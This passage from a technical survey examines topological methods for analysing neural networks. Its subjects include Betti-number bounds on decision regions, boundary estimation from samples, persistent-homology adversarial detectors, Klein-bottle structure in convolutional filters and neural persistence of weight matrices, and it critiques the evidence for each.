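| One | arctan | $((h-1)/n)^n$ | $O((n+h)^{n+2})$ |
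| One | tanh | $((h-1)/n)^n$ | not proved |
| Many | arctan | $2^{l-1}$ | $2^{h(2h-1)}\,O((nl+n)^{n+2h})$ |
| Many | tanh | $2^{l-1}$ | $2^{h(h-1)/2}\,O((nl+n)^{n+h})$ |

For a fixed number of inputs, the total grows only polynomially with the number of arctan neurons in a single layer, but it can grow exponentially with depth. With one input, for example, regions are sets of intervals. Twenty arctan neurons in one layer can produce at most 20 intervals, whereas ten layers of two neurons can produce at least 512. The upper bounds for deep networks are extremely loose, which is why Ballester and colleagues consider them hard to use in practice. For 20 tanh neurons, the bound contains a factor of $2^{190}$, or about $10^{57}$.

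Depth helps because layers can fold the input space, as Bianchini and Scarselli explain in *On the complexity of shallow and deep neural network classifiers* (2014). For example, a layer can compute 2x for x up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x above that, which maps each half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval. If the rest of the network gives a positive score to inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the full network gives a positive score to inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8. Each additional fold doubles the number of intervals and needs only two ReLU neurons.

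Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use folding to bound each Betti number separately. Their network's folding layers divide a $d$-dimensional cube into $M^d$ small cubes, and its last hidden layer creates rings or hollow shells around some of the corners. With two inputs and eight neurons per layer, $M$ is 4, 16 and 64 for one, two and three folding layers. Rings surround $(M/2)(M/2-1)$ interior corners, which gives 2, 56 and 992 respectively. At any fixed depth, the Betti numbers grow at most polynomially with width, but two hidden layers can still produce as many holes as desired if they are wide enough.

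*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) discusses a theorem that every decision region of a ReLU network is either empty or unbounded if the network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input. A network with two inputs and two neurons per hidden layer therefore can't have a disk as a decision region, however many layers it has.

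These theorems show what a network can do with some choice of weights, but training may never find those weights. Ergen and Grillo prove that small changes to the weights in their construction preserve the holes, so the construction does not depend on infinitely precise values. Their proof does not establish how often training produces anything similar.

### Does complicated data need a larger network?

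In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018) trained networks on data with known Betti numbers. They argue that if an architecture cannot produce a region with the same Betti numbers as the true region, every network with that architecture will misclassify something. A network that made no mistakes would produce exactly the true region, and therefore the same Betti numbers.

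The theorem doesn't determine how many mistakes the network will make. Suppose the true region is a ring and the network produces the same ring with a cut through it. The cut reduces β1 from 1 to 0, but the network misclassifies only the inputs inside the cut, which may be so thin that no test point falls there.

Guss and Salakhutdinov's experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. They sampled 5,000 points from disks and rings in the plane, with up to 30 pieces and 30 holes, and trained ReLU networks with one to six layers and between 1 and 500 neurons in the first layer. They trained each architecture from 100 random starting points. The networks failed to learn the data below a certain width. For data with two pieces and one hole, for instance, three-layer networks failed with fewer than four neurons in the first layer. More complicated data generally needed wider networks and took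 longer to learn. From these results, they conjectured that the largest possible number of pieces grows at least as fast as the first layer's width raised to the power of the depth. Ergen and Grillo later proved this conjecture.

Guss and Salakhutdinov also fitted a formula that predicts a minimum width from the Betti numbers, and applied it to data sets from the public repository OpenML. The best error at the predicted width was near zero in every case, but the prediction depended heavily on how long a bar had to be to count toward the Betti numbers. For one hidden layer, the formula multiplies β1 by β0 and a constant, then adds 2. It therefore predicts a minimum of two neurons for any data without holes, however many pieces they have. This prediction is of little use, because two ReLU neurons cannot enclose a single disk in the plane.

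They also looked for topology in real photographs by reducing the CIFAR-10 images to three dimensions and sampling 1,000 pictures of cars. They found one large loop, which they attribute to cars facing in different directions. The loop may be an artefact, because the original images have 3,072 dimensions and such a severe reduction can create or destroy loops.

A more basic difficulty is that complicated classes can have a simple boundary between them. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) gives the example of two tori on opposite sides of a plane. Each class has loops and a void, but a single neuron can separate them. Guss and Salakhutdinov acknowledge this possibility. The Betti numbers of the data determine the required region only if the classes fill the whole space, but real classes usually leave gaps that the boundary can pass through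 in many ways.

Beshkov therefore proposes measuring the Betti numbers of the network's output, which also works for regression, where there is no decision boundary. He shows that ReLU networks can create holes as well as remove them. With one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs, his construction maps the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 onto the outline of a triangle. Both ends go to the same corner, so the line segment becomes a loop. With eight hidden neurons, the same idea turns a filled disk into a hollow sphere.

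### Estimating a boundary from samples

Data points almost never lie exactly on the boundary, so estimating its shape requires some indirect method. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, use points that have members of the other class nearby. Their practical method, the labelled Vietoris–Rips complex, has three steps:

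1. Link each point to the points of the other class within some distance.
2. Link two points of the same class if they share a neighbour in the other class.
3. Fill in every set of mutually linked points, and compute barcodes as the distance grows.

A fixed distance threshold works badly when some parts of the boundary have fewer samples than others, so they also tried a locally scaled version, which adjusts the threshold according to how far each point is from its $k$th-nearest neighbour in the other class. In a test with 25 circular boundaries of five different sizes, both versions found all 25 loops. With the fixed threshold, the loops appeared in five groups, one for each size. Local scaling made them all appear at about the same time, which made them much easier to tell from noise.

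They prove that a related complex recovers the boundary's topology if every point on the boundary has a sample within about 0.17τ, where τ is the radius of the widest tube around the boundary that doesn't run into itself. This condition is hard to meet in high dimensions, because the number of small balls needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with the surface's dimension. The boundary between two classes of 784-pixel images has 783 dimensions, and the roughly 1,000 test images per class in their experiments are far too few to cover it.

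Li and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of labels needed by using active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the points to label. According to Ballester and colleagues, the aim was to recover the boundary's homology from a small but informative sample. Needing fewer labels is most useful when people have to provide them. A trained network can label any input in one forward pass, so when studying the network itself, the bigger problem is covering the boundary with sample points.

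Researchers with access to the network can also find points almost exactly on the boundary. They take two inputs that the network classifies differently and repeatedly halve the segment between them, keeping the half whose endpoints still get different labels. Twenty halvings shrink the segment by a factor of about a million. This solves the accuracy problem, but the points still cover only the parts of the boundary that the chosen segments cross.

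Ballester and colleagues describe two studies of how an architecture's decision boundaries vary with its weights. Petri and Leitão (2020) sampled points near the boundaries of networks with many different weights and measured how much their barcodes varied. A simple average of barcode size correlated with this measure, which takes more computation. Masden (2022) computed the exact topology of boundaries in small untrained ReLU networks, using the fact that these networks divide the input space into polyhedra. Networks with two hidden layers had more varied boundaries than those with one. The exact method is impractical for images because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

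### Choosing a trained network

Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted to help customers choose among ready-made classifiers. They trained a network on each of the 45 pairs of classes in each of three collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each network, they computed labelled barcodes from the test images and the network's predicted labels, then measured its complexity by adding up β0 and β1 over all thresholds. They measured each data set's complexity in the same way, but with the true labels.

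On average, the five networks closest in complexity to a data set classified it more accurately than the five farthest away. The difference was largest when the farther networks were more complex than the data. Among networks less complex than the data, matching complexity made no significant difference on MNIST, and on the other two collections the least complex networks did slightly better.

Their main example is distinguishing 0 from 4, a task with a complexity of 479. The network trained on 0 and 9 has a complexity of 525 and reaches 96.08 percent accuracy on this task. The network trained on 0 and 5 has a complexity of 1,058 and reaches only 63.41 percent. But 4s look like 9s, so a network that separates 0 from 9 should do well on 0 and 4 regardless of its topology. The candidates in this example also include the network trained on 0 and 4. If the general comparison also included networks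 trained on the target task, each could raise the average accuracy of the closest five by about 10 percentage points when the other four performed at chance.

The complexity scores seem to measure mostly how similar the two classes look. For digits, the summed β0 is highest for 4 and 9 (1,682), followed by 3 and 5 (1,292) and 7 and 9 (1,283), and lowest for 0 and 1 (153). For clothing, pullovers and coats score 2,497, but trousers and sneakers only 79. Ranking the pairs by the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier might well give a similar order, and would be a good baseline for this method.

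It is also doubtful that the scores describe the networks. A network's score depends only on how it labels the test images, so an accurate network gets nearly the same score as the data. The published H1 scores for all 45 pairs of digits are identical for the networks and the data, which is surprising because even the best networks made a few mistakes. Two networks that agree on every test image would get the same score even if their boundaries differed everywhere else.

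### Are the regions of image networks connected?

In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018), Fawzi and colleagues searched large image classifiers for paths between images in the same class along which the network's prediction never changes. They concluded from these searches that each class's region of input space appears to be connected. They also found that the decision boundary near real images is flat in most directions and curved in only a few.

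A path proves that its two ends are in the same piece. But a search between selected images could easily miss small isolated pockets elsewhere, and a connected region can still have holes. The result fits the theory, because a deep network that can produce thousands of pieces won't necessarily do so when trained. It also makes the number of pieces an unlikely explanation for why some image networks are more fragile than others.

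### Why small changes can fool a network

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a network's answer. Guss and Salakhutdinov suggest that these examples are linked to topology, because a network that cannot produce the right number of holes can approximate the data but still gets some sets of inputs wrong. However, a network with a simple boundary can be just as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

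A linear classifier has a flat boundary and no holes in either region, but small changes to an image can still change its answer. For example, a classifier might take images with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and have weights that are all 1 or −1. If an image has a score of 10, the answer changes when every pixel moves by just over 10/784, or about 0.013, in the direction that lowers the score. That is slightly more than three of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. The small changes add up because they all lower the score.

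A boundary with many holes can also be robust. If the classes are at least 1 apart and the boundary runs midway between them, no change smaller than 0.5 can move a data point across it, however many rings or pieces it has. Stretching the input space can move a boundary closer to the data or farther away without changing its Betti numbers. Whether a small change succeeds depends on the distance from the input to the boundary. The score is only a rough guide to this distance, since doubling all the scores leaves the boundary where it was.

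The curvature of the decision boundary determines in how many directions a small change to the input can cross it. Near a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, a random direction points only slightly towards the boundary, so random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest change that crosses it, or 28 times as large for an image of 784 pixels. Fawzi and colleagues found that the network is most vulnerable in the directions in which the boundary curves, and they used this curvature to detect altered images.

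Barcodes can still contain information about vulnerability, because they depend on curvature and spacing as well as holes. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (Adams and Moy, 2021) describes experiments in which Bubenik and colleagues estimated a space's curvature from the barcodes of points sampled on a disk. The disks all have the same topology whatever their curvature, so the information must come from geometry. So even if a barcode predicts vulnerability, that doesn't show that holes in the boundary cause it.

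### Detecting altered images from activation graphs

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, looked inside the network for signs that an input had been altered. For each input, they built an activation graph, which consists of the network's connections weighted by the signal each one carries. The most persistent parts of the graph differed between normal and altered images, and a detector based on this difference reached 98 percent accuracy on MNIST.

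In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) suggested a reason for such differences. The signal from a normal image is concentrated in a few heavily used connections, while the signal from an altered image spreads into connections that training has developed less. They found this pattern in several data sets and architectures and used it to detect altered images.

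The explanation suggests a simpler detector, which would measure the share of the total signal carried by the strongest connections and would need no homology. The stability theorem is another reason to try such a baseline. For a fixed graph, the bottleneck distance between two barcodes can't exceed the largest change in any connection's weight, so any difference between the barcodes must also be present in the raw weights. The barcode might summarise that difference well, but a classifier trained directly on the weights has at least as much information.

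High detection rates can also disappear once attackers know about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against ten detectors, none based on persistent homology, and bypassed all ten. They also warned that results on MNIST often do not carry over to harder images, and this warning applies to the 98 percent result.

An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that fools both the network and the detector, and persistent homology does not obviously make this search harder. The search is easiest when the detector's output changes smoothly with the image, which barcodes usually allow because the length of a bar depends on the weights of particular connections. Chen and colleagues (2019) used the same property to remove weakly supported pieces of a boundary during training.

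## Circles and Klein bottles in convolutional filters

The weights of an image network can also form a point cloud, and the best-known result about its shape builds on earlier work on photographs. In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov, de Silva and colleagues (2008) concluded that small, high-contrast patches of natural photographs concentrate near a Klein bottle, a one-sided closed surface. A decade later, Carlsson looked for the same shape in the filters of trained networks.

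### The shape of image patches

A 3×3 patch of a greyscale photograph has nine brightness values, so it is a point in nine dimensions. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford collected about 4.5 million such patches from photographs taken around Groningen. According to Carlsson's *Topology and Data* (2009), they took 5,000 random patches from each image and kept the 20 percent with the most contrast, because nearly uniform patches would otherwise dominate. They then subtracted each patch's mean brightness and divided by its contrast. As a result, patches that differ only in brightness or contrast become the same point, and all the points lie on what is essentially a seven-dimensional sphere.

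The points cover the whole sphere, but very unevenly. *From the Topology of Natural Images to Topological CNNs* (Sheng, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues had already found, without using homology, that about half the patches lie within 26 degrees of a surface of blurred edges, and that the region within that distance has only about 9 percent of the sphere's volume.

To select the densest patches, Carlsson and his co-authors measured each patch's distance to its $k$th-nearest neighbour and kept a fixed percentage with the smallest distances. A smaller $k$ reveals finer detail because it averages the density over a smaller neighbourhood. In the densest 30 percent of a sample of 50,000 patches, they found one long H1 bar with $k$ = 300 and five with $k$ = 15.

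The single bar comes from the primary circle, which consists of patches that brighten steadily in one direction, at any angle. The five bars fit a model that adds two secondary circles. One goes from a vertical edge to a vertical line, then to the reversed edge and the reversed line, and the other does the same for horizontal edges and lines. Each secondary circle crosses the primary circle twice, so the three circles form a graph with four crossing points and eight arcs. This graph has 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 independent loops.

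### Why the formula gives a Klein bottle

One family of polynomials describes all these patches:

$$p(x,y) = c(ax+by) + d(ax+by)^2, \qquad a^2+b^2=1, \quad c^2+d^2=1$$

Evaluating $p$ at the nine points where $x$ and $y$ are each −1, 0 or 1 gives a patch, which is then centred and normalised like the others. The pair $(a,b)$ is the direction in which the brightness varies, and $(c,d)$ determines how it varies. When $d=0$, the brightness changes at a constant rate in that direction, and when $c=0$ and $d=-1$, the patch shows a bright line on a dark background.

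Each pair is a point on a circle, so together they describe a torus. But every patch appears twice on this torus, because

$$(a,b,c,d) \sim (-a,-b,-c,d)$$

Reversing the direction changes the sign of $ax+by$. The sign change in $c$ cancels this in the first term, and squaring removes it in the second.

With $(a,b)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and $(c,d)=(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$, the rule identifies $(\theta,\varphi)$ with $(\theta+\pi,\pi-\varphi)$. Letting θ run from 0 to π is therefore enough, and gives a tube whose two ends have to be joined. The point φ at one end meets π − φ at the other, so one end has to be flipped before joining. The result is a Klein bottle, whereas joining the ends without the flip would make a torus.

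The primary circle is the part with $d=0$, where $c$ is 1 or −1. The rule merges $(a,b,1,0)$ with $(-a,-b,-1,0)$, which leaves one patch for each direction. Fixing $(a,b)$ at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and varying $(c,d)$ gives the secondary circles.

With arithmetic modulo 2, the Klein bottle and the torus both have Betti numbers (1, 2, 1). Modulo 3, the torus has the same Betti numbers, but the Klein bottle has (1, 1, 0). This is because the Klein bottle has a loop that bounds a region only when traversed twice. The loop counts as a hole modulo 2, where twice anything is zero, but not modulo 3. Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, confirmed this difference between modulo 2 and modulo 3 with 500 ideal 3×3 filters generated from a similar formula.

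The evidence for a Klein bottle in real patches is weaker than the evidence for the circle. Carlsson reports that neither a looser density threshold nor more data produced the expected void. He and his co-authors inferred from the theoretical model that diagonal lines were too rare to appear among the dense patches. They therefore chose 30 random points from the missing part of the theoretical surface and added the real patches closest to those points to a sample of 10,000. The barcode matched a Klein bottle, including with coefficients modulo 3, only after this addition. The data are consistent with the surface, but the researchers used the model to select some of the data that confirmed it. Sheng's summary omits this step.

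Other work partly supports these findings. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* reports a circle in 8×8 patches and a Klein bottle in 9×9 patches. Carlsson wondered whether the preference for vertical and horizontal lines came from the scenes or from the camera's pixel grid. Lecture slides from LTCC, a London training centre for doctoral students in mathematics, describe repeating the experiment with the camera held at 45 degrees. The secondary circles still favoured true vertical and horizontal, which suggests that the preference came from the scenes.

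### The same analysis on trained filters

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. A filter has a separate grid for each input channel, such as red, green or blue. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, analysed these grids almost exactly as if they were image patches:

1. Treat every 3×3 grid in a layer as a point in nine dimensions.
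2. Subtract its mean and divide by its length.
3. Keep the densest points, again using the distance to the $k$th-nearest neighbour.
4. Draw a Mapper graph with the first two principal components as filter functions, or compute a barcode.

For instance, they trained 100 small networks on MNIST to about 99 percent accuracy. Each network had 64 first-layer filters, giving 6,400 points in total, of which the density step kept 1,920. The barcode showed one persistent loop, and the Mapper graph was a ring of edge filters in every orientation. The table summarises this and their other results for small networks.

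| Training images | Layer | $k$ | Share kept | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 200 | 30% | One circle |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 10% | Very weak circle |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 1 | 200 | 50% | Five clusters, no significant circle |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 2 | 15 | 10% | One circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 1 | 200 | 14% | One circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 1 | 100 | 35% | Three circles |
| CIFAR-10, colour, no max-pooling | 1 | 200 | 32% | Two circles crossing twice |

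Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In the two-circle case, the weaker circle was the primary circle, and the stronger one had no counterpart in the photographs.

The structure also changed during training. In the first layer of the colour networks, the circle appeared after 300 training steps, broke apart at 500 and returned at 1,500 with some additional structure inside it. In the second layer, it appeared at 1,000 steps. In the grey networks, the first-layer circle appeared at 400 steps and broke apart at 500, and a circle began to appear in the second layer at 2,000. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that the second layer may be compensating for the loss of the circle in the first. Disabling the edge filters in one layer and continuing training would test this.

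Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also examined VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. Its first layer has only 192 grids, too few for the method. In layers 2 to 12, the primary circle was the dominant structure in the Mapper graphs. Several of the deeper layers also had patterns that do not belong to the Klein bottle, such as a bright spot and two crossing lines in layer 5. In layer 13 another circle was dominant. That circle already appeared in layer 5 of the related network VGG19, so the layer where a structure appears depends on the network as well as on the images.

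### Thresholds, and a simpler account of the circle

The two rows for colour networks with max-pooling describe the same 11,520 filters, which contain one circle or three depending on the density settings. Both structures may be real, since edges could be the most common filters and lines the next most common. But the settings differ between analyses, so an analyst who tries several can choose the clearest result. Counting the long bars over a full grid of values for $k$ and the share of filters kept would show how stable each structure is.

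Pooling networks also limits what the MNIST result shows. Each network contributes only about 19 of the 1,920 remaining points, so the ring shows that the 100 networks together use every edge direction, but not that any single network does. The second-layer results for CIFAR-10 are stronger in this respect, because a circle also appeared in the Mapper graph of a single network.

The primary circle may be a consequence of linear correlations and normalisation. Every ramp is a weighted sum of one horizontal and one vertical ramp, so the circle lies in a plane that PCA can find. If the raw filters were Gaussian and varied strongly along these two ramps but very little in other directions, they would form a flat cloud with no hole. Dividing each point by its length would then push nearly all of them onto a ring, and the density step would remove most of the rest. A Gaussian null model with the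 same covariances as the raw filters could therefore produce the same long bar.

One could measure the primary circle directly by fitting each filter with the horizontal and vertical ramps and recording the fraction of its squared length they explain. For random centred 3×3 filters, this fraction averages a quarter, because the ramps span two of the eight dimensions. The fit also gives the angle of each edge, and a histogram of the angles would show whether they cover the full circle or cluster around a few directions, as they may in the grey CIFAR-10 networks. Together, these measurements would provide most of the information that the H1 bar gives about the primary circle.

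The secondary circles are harder to explain by covariances alone. Ramps and lines in all directions span five dimensions, and normalising a Gaussian cloud about equally wide in all five would produce a sphere without long loops. The three-circle result therefore indicates that each common filter varies in only one direction and that lines tend to be vertical or horizontal. Fitting each filter with a general quadratic polynomial could test the same claim, but the topological analysis produced it without anyone specifying it in advance.

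### The link to generalization

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson proposed that a simple, strong structure in a network's filters indicates that it handles new data well. They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. Networks whose first-layer filters were fixed to evenly spaced points on the primary circle reached 28 percent accuracy, compared with 12 percent for fixed random filters, 11 percent for ordinary training, and about 10 percent for guessing.

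The comparison with random filters does not isolate the effect of the circle. The weights of a circle filter sum to zero, unlike those of most random filters, so its output does not depend on overall brightness, which differs greatly between white digits on black and photographs of houses. Random filters with their means subtracted, or a few standard edge detectors, would be a fairer control.

In the other direction, networks trained on SVHN reached 54 percent accuracy on MNIST. Their longest-lived first-layer loop had a lifetime of 1.27, compared with 1.10 for networks trained on MNIST and 1.73 for a densely sampled circle of radius 1. This matches the hypothesis, but the two data sets also differ in variety. Loop lifetime and test accuracy also rose together during training, but so would test accuracy and almost any other quantity that training improves. Ballester and colleagues describe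 the link between the topology of the weights and generalization only as a possible correlation.

### Building the circle into the network

*Topological Deep Learning* by Love, Filippenko, Maroulas and colleagues (2021), not to be confused with Hajij and Istvan's work of the same name, introduces two kinds of network layer based on these findings. One has fixed filters taken from evenly spaced points on the circle or Klein bottle. The other has trainable weights, but each channel corresponds to a point on one of these shapes and only channels with nearby points are connected, which removes many connections.

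After training on only 1,000 images, networks with two convolutional layers were more accurate with Klein filters than with conventional ones, especially on SVHN and on USPS, a set of low-resolution handwritten digits. A network with both kinds of Klein layer scored 30 percent when trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, while the conventional network scored 10 percent. When trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, the Klein network exceeded 60 percent.

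For video, they used Klein patches that stay still, move or rotate as the first layer of a 12-layer network. On UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of human actions, the modified network reached 70 percent accuracy after 100 passes through the data, compared with 55 percent for the conventional one. This is their most impressive result, because only the first layer differed. They also trained both networks on one set of action videos and tested them on another, where the modified network scored about 65 percent and the conventional one about 52 percent. That test set had only 29 videos, so the difference is about four videos.

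These gains show that good fixed filters help, but the filters need not come from a Klein bottle. Gabor filters, which are waves at a chosen angle that fade towards the edges, have long been standard edge and line detectors. Love and colleagues show that the Klein filters closely resemble a subset of them. In their comparison, the Klein filters did as well as the Gabor filters or better, but all four angles in the Gabor set were diagonal, so it had no vertical or horizontal edge detectors. Beketov and Snopov cite work in which drawing the initial filters from the Gabor family also made several standard networks train faster. The Klein bottle does provide a principled way to choose two of the Gabor family's five parameters.

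### Attempts to repeat and extend the work

Gunnar Carlsson co-wrote the patch study, the filter study and the paper on Klein layers, so independent replications would be especially valuable. After presenting all three in his March 2026 talk, Sheng said he had tried to reproduce some of the results, with "little success so far". He didn't say which results, and an unfinished attempt is weak evidence against them.

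Other recent papers build on the work without testing its main claims. *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) prepares the filters in the same way and tracks the persistent entropy of their barcodes during training, but persistent entropy alone cannot identify a circle. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same circle and Klein layers. Beketov and Snopov built a generative model whose latent space is a Klein bottle, hoping it could supply filters for image networks. The model was difficult to train on filters, so they demonstrated it on artificial images of circles.

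The method also relies on each convolutional filter being a tiny image with only nine values. The essay on mechanistic interpretability reports that applying the same approach directly to the weights or activations of language models gives limited insight.

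## Neural persistence of weight graphs

A fully connected layer links every input to every neuron, so it has no small filters to treat as image patches, but its weight matrix describes a graph with the weights as connection strengths. In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) turned the H0 barcode of this graph into a single score. They wanted to measure a network's complexity and decide when to stop training, without using any data beyond the training set.

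### From a weight matrix to a score

The calculation has six steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the whole network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Treat each layer as a bipartite graph, which has two groups of vertices and edges only between the groups. The layer's inputs form one group, its outputs form the other, and every weight is an edge.
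3. Start with all the vertices and no edges, then add the edges from strongest to weakest.
4. Whenever an edge of weight $w$ joins two separate pieces, record a bar of length $1-w$.
5. Raise the bar lengths to the power $p$ (usually 2), add them and take the $p$-th root. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, divide the result by $(n+m-1)^{1/p}$, the largest value that Rieck and colleagues derive.
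6. Average the scores of all the layers.

The edges that join pieces are the edges of a maximum spanning tree $T$, so the score of a layer before the division is

$$\mathrm{NP}(W) = \Big(\sum_{w \in T} (1-w)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Computing neural persistence only requires sorting the weights and building the tree. For a layer with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the tree contains 793 of the 7,840 edges. The published versions also count the connected component that never dies as a bar of length 1, which adds 1 to the sum.

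A high score means that most tree edges are weak compared with the largest weight in the network, so one outlier can change the score greatly. If all 7,840 weights are equal, the score is 0. Doubling one weight halves all the others in step 1, which raises the normalised score to about 0.5.

The arrangement of the weights matters too, as two small matrices show:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&1&1\\1&0.1&1\\1&1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

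Each graph has six vertices, three for rows and three for columns, so its tree has five edges. In A, edges of weight 1 connect the last two rows to all three columns, and four of them are in the tree. The first row can join only through an edge of weight 0.1, which gives one bar of length 0.9 and a score of 0.9. In B, the six edges of weight 1 form a ring through all six vertices, so the tree uses only edges of weight 1 and the score is 0.

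Both matrices have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.18. Therefore, no statistic that ignores the positions of the weights can replace neural persistence for every possible matrix, but such a statistic could replace it for the matrices that training produces.

### What the original experiments found

Rieck and colleagues first compared single-layer networks trained on MNIST with random matrices, using 100 examples of each kind. The trained networks' neural persistence scores clearly differed from those of the random matrices. Networks whose training had diverged scored about the same as Gaussian random matrices, and matrices with uniformly distributed entries scored much lower.

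The two kinds of random matrix score differently because their entries are distributed differently. In a uniform matrix, the strongest of an input's ten weights is usually close to the largest weight in the whole matrix, but in a Gaussian matrix it is far below. For 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the normalised scores are roughly 0.1 for uniform matrices and 0.5 for Gaussian ones. Trained weights have a different distribution again, so comparing them with random matrices does not show that training arranges the weights in any particular way.

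"Neural Persistence: A Complexity Measure for Deep Neural Networks Using Algebraic Topology" compares well-trained networks with networks deliberately trained badly, using a learning rate so low that accuracy reached only 38 to 65 percent instead of about 91 percent. Neural persistence separated the two groups, but the clustering coefficient, a standard graph statistic, did not. Weights stay close to their initial values at such a low learning rate, so a simple measure of their spread might have separated the networks as well.

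Rieck and colleagues also tested how two common training techniques affect neural persistence. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, and batch normalization rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples. They trained 50 networks on MNIST with each technique and 50 with neither. Both techniques raised neural persistence and test accuracy, and dropout raised both by more.

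The most practical proposal was early stopping, which means ending training before a network starts to memorise its training data. Engineers usually set aside validation data and stop when the error on those data (the validation loss) no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence had not increased for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data). On Fashion-MNIST, their rule stopped training an average of 0.53 epochs earlier than the validation-loss rule, and accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower on average. These averages cover 625 combinations of the waiting time and the epoch at which monitoring began.

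The rule also helped when many training labels were wrong. Early stopping based on validation loss then triggered late or never, which led to overfitting, while the stopping time based on neural persistence remained stable. Results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. Accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points in some settings, while others took up to 15 extra epochs to train. In a small convolutional network, the rule reduced accuracy by up to 4 percentage points and never improved it.

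The score doesn't show how well a network performs. Rieck and colleagues started some small networks with an average score of 0.90 and others with 0.38, and both kinds classified at chance level before training. After training, networks that had started high and finished between 0.90 and 0.95 had validation accuracies from about 10 to 86 percent. Only the time at which the score stops rising is informative, and many other quantities also stop changing when the weights do. Rieck and colleagues tried one alternative, the $p$-norm of all the weights, but it never triggered the stopping rule.

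### Row and column maxima

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, asked which properties of a weight matrix determine its score. They began with the spanning tree. When edges enter from strongest to weakest, the first edge to reach a vertex is that vertex's strongest, and it always joins two separate pieces. The tree therefore contains the largest entry of every row and every column. This leads to a lower bound on the score:

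$$L = \Big(\sum_{\text{rows}} (1-\text{row maximum})^p + \sum_{\text{columns}} (1-\text{column maximum})^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Some entries are the largest in both their row and their column, so the row and column maxima may not account for every edge in the tree. The upper bound counts such entries once and gives the remaining edges a weight of 0, which makes the score as large as possible.

The lower bound is 0.9 for matrix A and 0 for matrix B, the same as their scores without the piece that never dies. On 10,000 artificial matrices, the lower bound differed from the true score by 0.004 on average and the upper bound by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neural persistence is therefore almost entirely a summary of row and column maxima, which a program can calculate without building a tree.

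According to Girrbach and colleagues, two properties influence these maxima most. The first is the variance of the weights after step 1. In practice, a low variance goes with a low mean, because most weights are then tiny compared with the largest. The row and column maxima are also small in that case, so the score is high. The second is whether large weights concentrate in particular rows or columns. If they do, as in A, the remaining rows or columns have small maxima, which also raises the score.

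The bounds also show a problem with comparing layers of different sizes. The largest of 100 random weights is usually closer to the overall maximum than the largest of 10. For weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it averages 0.99 instead of 0.91. Girrbach and colleagues confirmed that the normalised score falls as a matrix grows, even when the weight distribution stays the same, so dividing by the largest possible score does not correct for size.

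### Shuffling the weights

To find out how much arrangement matters in real networks, Girrbach and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of trained weight matrices. This preserves the variance and every other statistic of the values but destroys any concentration in rows or columns. They trained networks with two to four layers of weights and 50 to 650 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. They trained 20 networks for each combination of architecture and data set, and 20 single-layer linear classifiers for each data set.

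In the linear classifiers, shuffling changed the score by much more than 0.02, the typical variation between training runs. This makes sense because each row belongs to one pixel. Pixels that help distinguish the classes get large weights, while the row for a corner pixel that is nearly always blank resembles the first row of A.

Even so, the arrangement varied little between classifiers trained on the same data. Within each data set, the logarithm of the variance explained about 99 percent of the variation in neural persistence.

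In deep networks, shuffling clearly affected only the first layer, which is connected to the pixels. A statistical test found a difference between original and shuffled scores in 60 of 72 cases for first layers and none of 144 for later layers. The test is not very sensitive because it treated the original and shuffled matrices as independent samples, although each pair contains the same weights. A paired test might find small differences. The size of the changes is more convincing evidence, since most were below 0.02.

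Shuffling a later layer would almost certainly ruin the network's accuracy, because what a network computes depends on which neurons its weights connect. The later layers have structure that neural persistence doesn't detect.

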